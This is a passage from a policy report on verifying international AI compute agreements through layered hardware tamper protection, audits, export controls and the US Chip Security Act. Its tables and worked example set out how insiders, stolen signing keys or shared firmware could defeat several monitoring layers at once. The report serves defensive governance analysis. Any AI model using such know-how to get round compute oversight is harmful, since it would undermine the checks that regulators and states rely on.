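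These percentages are illustrations, because there seem to be no published measurements of how often one cause defeats several layers of AI hardware protection. The formula also treats the shared cause as random, but attackers choose their methods, and one who has found the shared weakness can use it every time. An average detection chance of 94% could therefore mean that most attackers face a 99% chance of detection while a few face none.

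### What could defeat several layers at once?

The table lists some likely shared causes. The entries are inferences from the designs described earlier.

| Shared cause | How it defeats several layers | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's signing key | A thief can sign false reports or altered firmware for every device that trusts the key | Use different keys for the package, rack and hall, held by different organisations |
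| One maintenance visit | A technician opens the rack, reaches the packages and resets the sensors afterwards | Have someone else inspect the work and re-arm the sensors |
| One insider | The same person has passwords for the rack and controls the cameras | Give nobody credentials for more than one layer |
| One firmware supplier | The same flaw is in the package, the BMC and the gateway | Use independently written firmware in at least one layer |

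If an accelerator can decrypt its firmware only with a key derived from its intact casing, breaking the casing should leave the chip useless. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker needs to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock every captured device, and one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it without access to the data center. A second casing that relied on the same firmware would not protect against this leak.

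Using several suppliers reduces some of these risks. The Oxford report suggests that the Verifier, the Prover and a trusted third party could each supply a system that hashes the same network traffic, with any mismatch alerting all three. A flaw in one supplier's product would then be unlikely to affect the others, but a technician with access to the cabinet holding all three systems could still interfere with them in one visit.

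### Who watches what?

Each boundary is best suited to the facts it can establish directly. This suggests a division of duties:

- **The package** holds the signing keys and counts the accelerator's operations. These have to stay trustworthy even if someone moves the accelerator.
- **The server or rack** fixes the configuration. It records which accelerators are in which positions, what firmware the controllers run, and which devices may communicate.
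- **The hall** controls people and outside links. Its cameras, entrance checks and gateways show who touched a machine, what they brought with them, and what data left the building.

In an invented example of how the records fit together, the four accelerators in a tray stop sending their regular "all OK" signals at 02:10 and resume at 02:52.

The first evidence comes from the four packages, which all sign new reports with the right identities and have operation counts that match the last ones before the interruption. This makes an ordinary swap unlikely, but the reports would look the same if someone had extracted the keys. The tray can't rejoin the cluster until the Verifier clears it, because the other accelerators won't exchange session keys with it before then.

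The rack's records show that the tray left its slot at 02:11 and returned at 02:50. The accelerators are in their original positions, but the BMC is running a different firmware version. The repair request was for a leaking coolant connector, and fixing one doesn't require new firmware.

The hall's cameras show a technician carrying the tray to a repair bench, where a trolley blocks the view for nine minutes. The entrance records list no laboratory equipment, and the gateways show no unusual traffic. Nine minutes is probably too short to open a package and alter its circuits, but long enough to change the BMC's firmware or attach a small device.

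The Verifier now has a specific problem to investigate, so an inspector opens the tray, looks for added parts, restores the approved firmware and authorises new keys. The packages' reports would have looked normal on their own, and the camera footage would have shown only a routine repair. But if the technician's company also maintained the cameras and the rack's sensors, all three sets of records would be less convincing.

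### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper led by Mauricio Baker, extends layering beyond physical boundaries. It divides verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the Prover really did the work it declared.
2. Confirm that the declared work followed the rules.
3. Check that the declared data centers did no undeclared work.
4. Check that there are no undeclared data centers.

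In this scheme, a layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks, so each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. The table shows the six layers.

| Layer | Does it rely on the accelerator's own security features? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Yes | Flaws in the hardware may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | No | They need unencrypted traffic or the keys, and full coverage requires redesigned hardware |
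| Analog sensors, such as power meters, plus repeated computations | No | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | No | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | No | Its effectiveness is unclear and outsiders cannot easily check its findings |

Only one of the six layers depends on the accelerator's security features. The three layers that rely mainly on people can work without evidence from the chip. It is less clear whether the analog sensors are independent of the chip, because the Verifier also has to repeat some of the Prover's computations and may want to use the same type of chip to do so. A backdoor in that chip's design could then falsify both the original work and the check.

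Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The Prover could convert its code to run on hardware the Verifier trusts, or the Verifier could model how the Prover's chips should behave and compare this with physical measurements. The Verifier could also simulate the chips, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real hardware. Simulation would therefore be practical only for very small samples.

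The paper calls the six layers "largely independent", a judgement based on published research and 18 expert interviews. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review, and many of the technologies it describes do not exist or have not faced serious attacks. A state could weaken all three layers based on people by limiting a violation to a small, closely watched group, which could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews and make intelligence work harder. The Oxford report assumes that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open fields such as academic research, but not with military or secret government projects.

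Large AI projects are harder to keep secret for now because many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and neither list is likely to include everyone who could have reported a violation. If AI takes over more of the development work, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

People can also reveal attacks on the technical layers, because breaking a casing or planting a flaw in a chip takes specialists, any of whom might talk. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that changing an existing design normally requires several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail.

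Adding layers to one task does not strengthen the others. A Prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. Suppose the Verifier has a 99% chance of catching undeclared work in a declared data center, but only a 60% chance of finding an undeclared data center. The Prover will then build an undeclared one, and the overall chance of detection will be about 60%, however many casings the declared hall contains.

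### Is the extra complexity worth it?

The most obvious objection to nested boundaries is cost. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring might need a tap or sensor for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Relying on a single layer could cost even more, though. If that layer were on the chip and turned out to be flawed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the accelerator are easier to replace, which is a good reason to put at least one layer there.

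Each new layer also brings software that an attacker can target. This matters most for secrets. Extra layers give the Verifier more chances to detect a violation, but they also create more places from which data can leak. If three devices can each read a model's weights, and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

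Designers can limit this risk by giving the outer layers only hashes or encrypted data. Baker and colleagues also recommend simple devices that both parties have examined and that can physically send out only a limited amount of data.

More layers also produce more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in one test and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a rack of 72 accelerators would produce an alarm about every seven minutes.

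If two independent layers each detect 90% of tampering attempts, a Verifier that responds to either alarm catches 99% of attempts but has to deal with the false alarms from both layers. Waiting for both alarms removes most of the false ones but catches only 81% of attempts. A sensible compromise is to let either alarm start an investigation or erase replaceable keys, and to require both before permanently disabling an accelerator. This compromise would be too slow where an attacker could defeat the enforcement mechanism within seconds, so some packages might still need to disable themselves.

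Responsibility can become unclear when different organisations run different layers. The rack's manufacturer might blame the hall's operator for a missing record, while the operator blames a faulty sensor. Baker and colleagues propose reporting duties for a similar case, where a cloud company and its customer might blame each other. The company would have to report violations it could reasonably be expected to detect, and failing to report one would suggest complicity. They also suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from asking for an explanation to temporarily shutting down a cluster. A nested system would need similar rules for each layer, agreed before anything goes wrong.

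Interactions between layers are harder to anticipate. The Oxford report warns that combining cryptographic systems can create new kinds of failure. In its example, the Prover may later have to reveal the key that encrypted the traffic so that the Verifier can match recorded traffic to the original data. If that were the machine's permanent hardware key, the check would expose the secret that the machine's own security depends on. The report proposes that the machine generate a separate key for each job, so that the Prover never has to reveal the permanent one. Testers might miss this flaw if they tested the encryption and the traffic records separately, so they would need to attack the combined system.

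## Which boundary fits which agreement, owner and timetable?

A seal that only records a break-in is useful against a company that a regulator can visit, but useless on a chip that smugglers have taken abroad. The choice of boundary therefore depends on who owns the hardware and whether anyone can inspect it. It also depends on how many accelerators the owner needs to break the rule. For a cap of C operations on one training run, that number is

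N = C / (rut),

where r is the speed of one accelerator, u the share of that speed a real run achieves, and t the time available. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. The table assumes that u is 40% and that the run lasts 100 days. The treaty caps come from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
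| 10²⁴ | Strictest treaty proposal | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; another treaty proposal | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | Former US reporting rule | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Two further treaty proposals | 290,000 |

Newer accelerators are several times faster, so a single Vera Rubin rack could probably break the lowest cap.

### Exported chips that nobody can inspect

The first attackers are smugglers and middlemen, who may only need to move the hardware. The final buyer may have the support of a state's laboratories. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) cites a senator's office, which said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At $30,000 per H100, $100 million buys about 3,300, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about three months. Eight such purchases would together nearly reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

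Detecting diversion afterwards is rarely enough, because nobody can get the chips back. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, but a capable buyer may manage without either. The chips are also easy to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

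When chips may be smuggled, the protection has to travel with them and work without an inspector. The most plausible boundary is the package, combined with a usage licence that expires. A board or server casing could also work if opening it disables the accelerators, but tying an accelerator to its host does little when smugglers take complete servers. A hall boundary helps only before the chips are diverted, and only in countries that allow audits.

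No physical enclosure stops a prohibited customer from renting an accelerator remotely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a US rule issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. Enforcing such a rule requires checks on customers or their workloads.

### Domestic regulation with a right of entry

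A domestic regulator mostly faces companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that they will alter poorly protected firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit flaws in licence checks, but will seldom open a chip. The regulator can fine a company after discovering a violation, so detecting it afterwards is usually enough. Theft of model weights is an exception, because a fine doesn't recover them.

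Much of the evidence already exists in cloud companies' billing records, which show which accelerators a customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. The paper cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to deceive them. A customer could still split its work among several providers, and in one cited example a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could appear as 58 runs of 10²². The regulator has to combine the providers' records to notice this, whatever casings the providers use.

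The hall is the natural boundary here, with an inventory, unannounced visits and seals on selected machines. Server-level attestation could help a company prove what it ran without handing over its data. A package that destroys itself when opened is hard to justify when the owner can be taken to court, unless the regulator expects the chips to leave the country.

### An agreement between rival states

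A rival state has specialist laboratories and controls the territory where the hardware is. It could also sabotage chips before they reach the data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. That is less reassuring under a cap of 10²⁴, which a few hundred H100s could break.

Whether later detection is enough depends on the size of the declared clusters. A state would need 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations with 29,000 H100s, but only about three days with a million. Inspections every 90 days would be far too late for a run on a million H100s, so the Verifier would need continuous monitoring or hardware that stops the run.

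Undeclared chips are a separate problem. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular owner, including 1.12 million that it attributes to China. *How to Catch a GPU* projects that further tracing will leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The hall is the most plausible starting point for declared sites, because both states can examine the cameras and network taps without trusting the accelerators. Protected packages could add a second layer if both states can verify how they were made. Armed forces might need sealed containers instead.

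Each state would probably reject an off-switch controlled by the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even the IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear facility remotely. Several governments could jointly approve each licence, but the paper calls this speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one government doesn't answer.

### Retrofit or redesign?

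The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to govern AI through hardware: controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design. The first can start with existing chips. The table compares how long different changes might take.

| What has to change | Examples | Likely wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or the building | Inventories, cameras, location checks, licensing firmware | Months to about a year | Existing practice and design estimates |
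| Equipment around existing accelerators | Network taps, board and server casings | Several years for strong physical protection | Designers' estimate |
| Server or rack | Trays with separate protection, restricted management controllers | At least one product generation | Inference; no published estimate found |
| Accelerator | Secure meters, off-switches, guarantee chiplets | About 4 to 8 years | Two sets of estimates |

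A manufacturer can spread software quickly by requiring customers to use it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will require neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips' locations for US government audits. The announcement suggests that tracking is practical with cooperative customers, despite the industry's earlier doubts, but it does not show that tracking would work against an owner determined to spoof it.

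A redesign leaves existing chips unchanged, and how much this matters depends on the agreement's cap. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips made before the redesign would supply only an eighth of it after three years. An agreement about the very largest training runs could eventually neglect them, but a few hundred old chips could still break a cap of 10²⁴. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s. The paper suggests that checks outside the chip might cover older hardware, but leaves open whether they would cover every case.

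### How far can the 2026 ratings be trusted?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Its main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering and off-switches, are among the least mature.

The paper's ratings are based on the author's reading of the literature, without an expert panel or new tests. Secret work by companies or governments may be further along. The paper rates workload attestation as research-stage, partly because confidential computing on GPUs reportedly did not work across several accelerators. NVIDIA claims that it does on both Hopper and Rubin. The paper also lists workload attestation among the domestic tools that are deployable or near-term, which contradicts its rating.

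Its timetable is similarly uncertain. The paper argues that governments can impose new chip designs only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. In its scenarios, that leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. Its estimates for development and deployment total 5.5 to 8 years. If work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which could be just in time or too late.

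*How to Catch a GPU*, from July, divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips will fail first as caps fall. The reasoning is plausible, but the figure of 10,000 H100s for reliable satellite detection comes from a single open-source analysis, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but detection may be much harder if a state deliberately hides a site. The paper leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

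### Does any law require tamper protection?

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers to report their own computing figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them. US export controls restrict sales but do not themselves provide a way to verify where a chip goes afterwards.

The US Chip Security Act would change this for exported chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the package.

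The clearest guide to the contents is the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version dated 28 June. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal. The June version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be any of the following:

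- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using software or firmware
- another method that the department accepts

None of these requires a tamper-protected casing. The second option could let a US cloud company vouch for its own chips abroad, if the department accepts that the company keeps them under secure control. The text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not apply to chips inside the United States.

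The bill would first require the department to study tamper protection. Within two years, the department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering, including their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities, and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. Designers need that estimate most and don't have it. The department could then require stronger mechanisms within two further years. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the same deadlines, the basic rule would be due by December 2027, but a tamper-protection requirement might not arrive until December 2030, if at all.

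### Objections and replies

Chip makers and buyers worry that attackers could exploit a mechanism built to check or stop a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects that such mechanisms would need extra components, power and processing, and that the necessary infrastructure and international coordination do not exist. These objections are strongest against remote off-switches, where one stolen key could affect a whole fleet. They hardly apply to an on-site inventory, because it adds nothing to the chip.

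Proponents suggest open designs that outsiders can examine and keys split among several parties. They concede that much remains unsolved, and O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to state attackers, owners' privacy, cost and time to large-scale use as open problems.

Loss of trust is harder to fix with engineering. A foreign buyer may reasonably avoid a chip that another government can disable, even if the switch is perfectly secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls encourage a rival to develop its own chips. The June version of the Chip Security Act would let the department waive the bill's requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. Supporters also see a benefit for buyers. The version introduced in the US Congress in 2025 included the expectation that better security would allow larger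 and faster shipments to partner countries.

Hardware enforcement is worth its cost mainly when the owner would remove any other control. A smuggler can replace ordinary software, and suspending cloud accounts does not stop a company that runs its own machines. Some sceptics ask why hardware should enforce rules that software or ordinary law could enforce as well, and for a cooperative cloud company this objection seems right. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, and a separate bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports.

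A broader objection is that counting computation may stop being useful for identifying dangerous AI, because developers can train capable models with less computation, copy abilities from larger models, or spread a run across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It also cites the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of computing infrastructure. The usual reply is to adjust the thresholds and also test finished models. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken checks on chips already being monitored. A lower threshold does make undeclared chips more dangerous, which no tamper boundary can prevent.

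Hardware controls could also concentrate power. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, and two co-authors have warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench those who already control computing power. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would limit abuse by any one of them, but it would not protect a company or university from rules that all the governments support. Independent courts and a right of appeal would offer more protection than a stronger casing.
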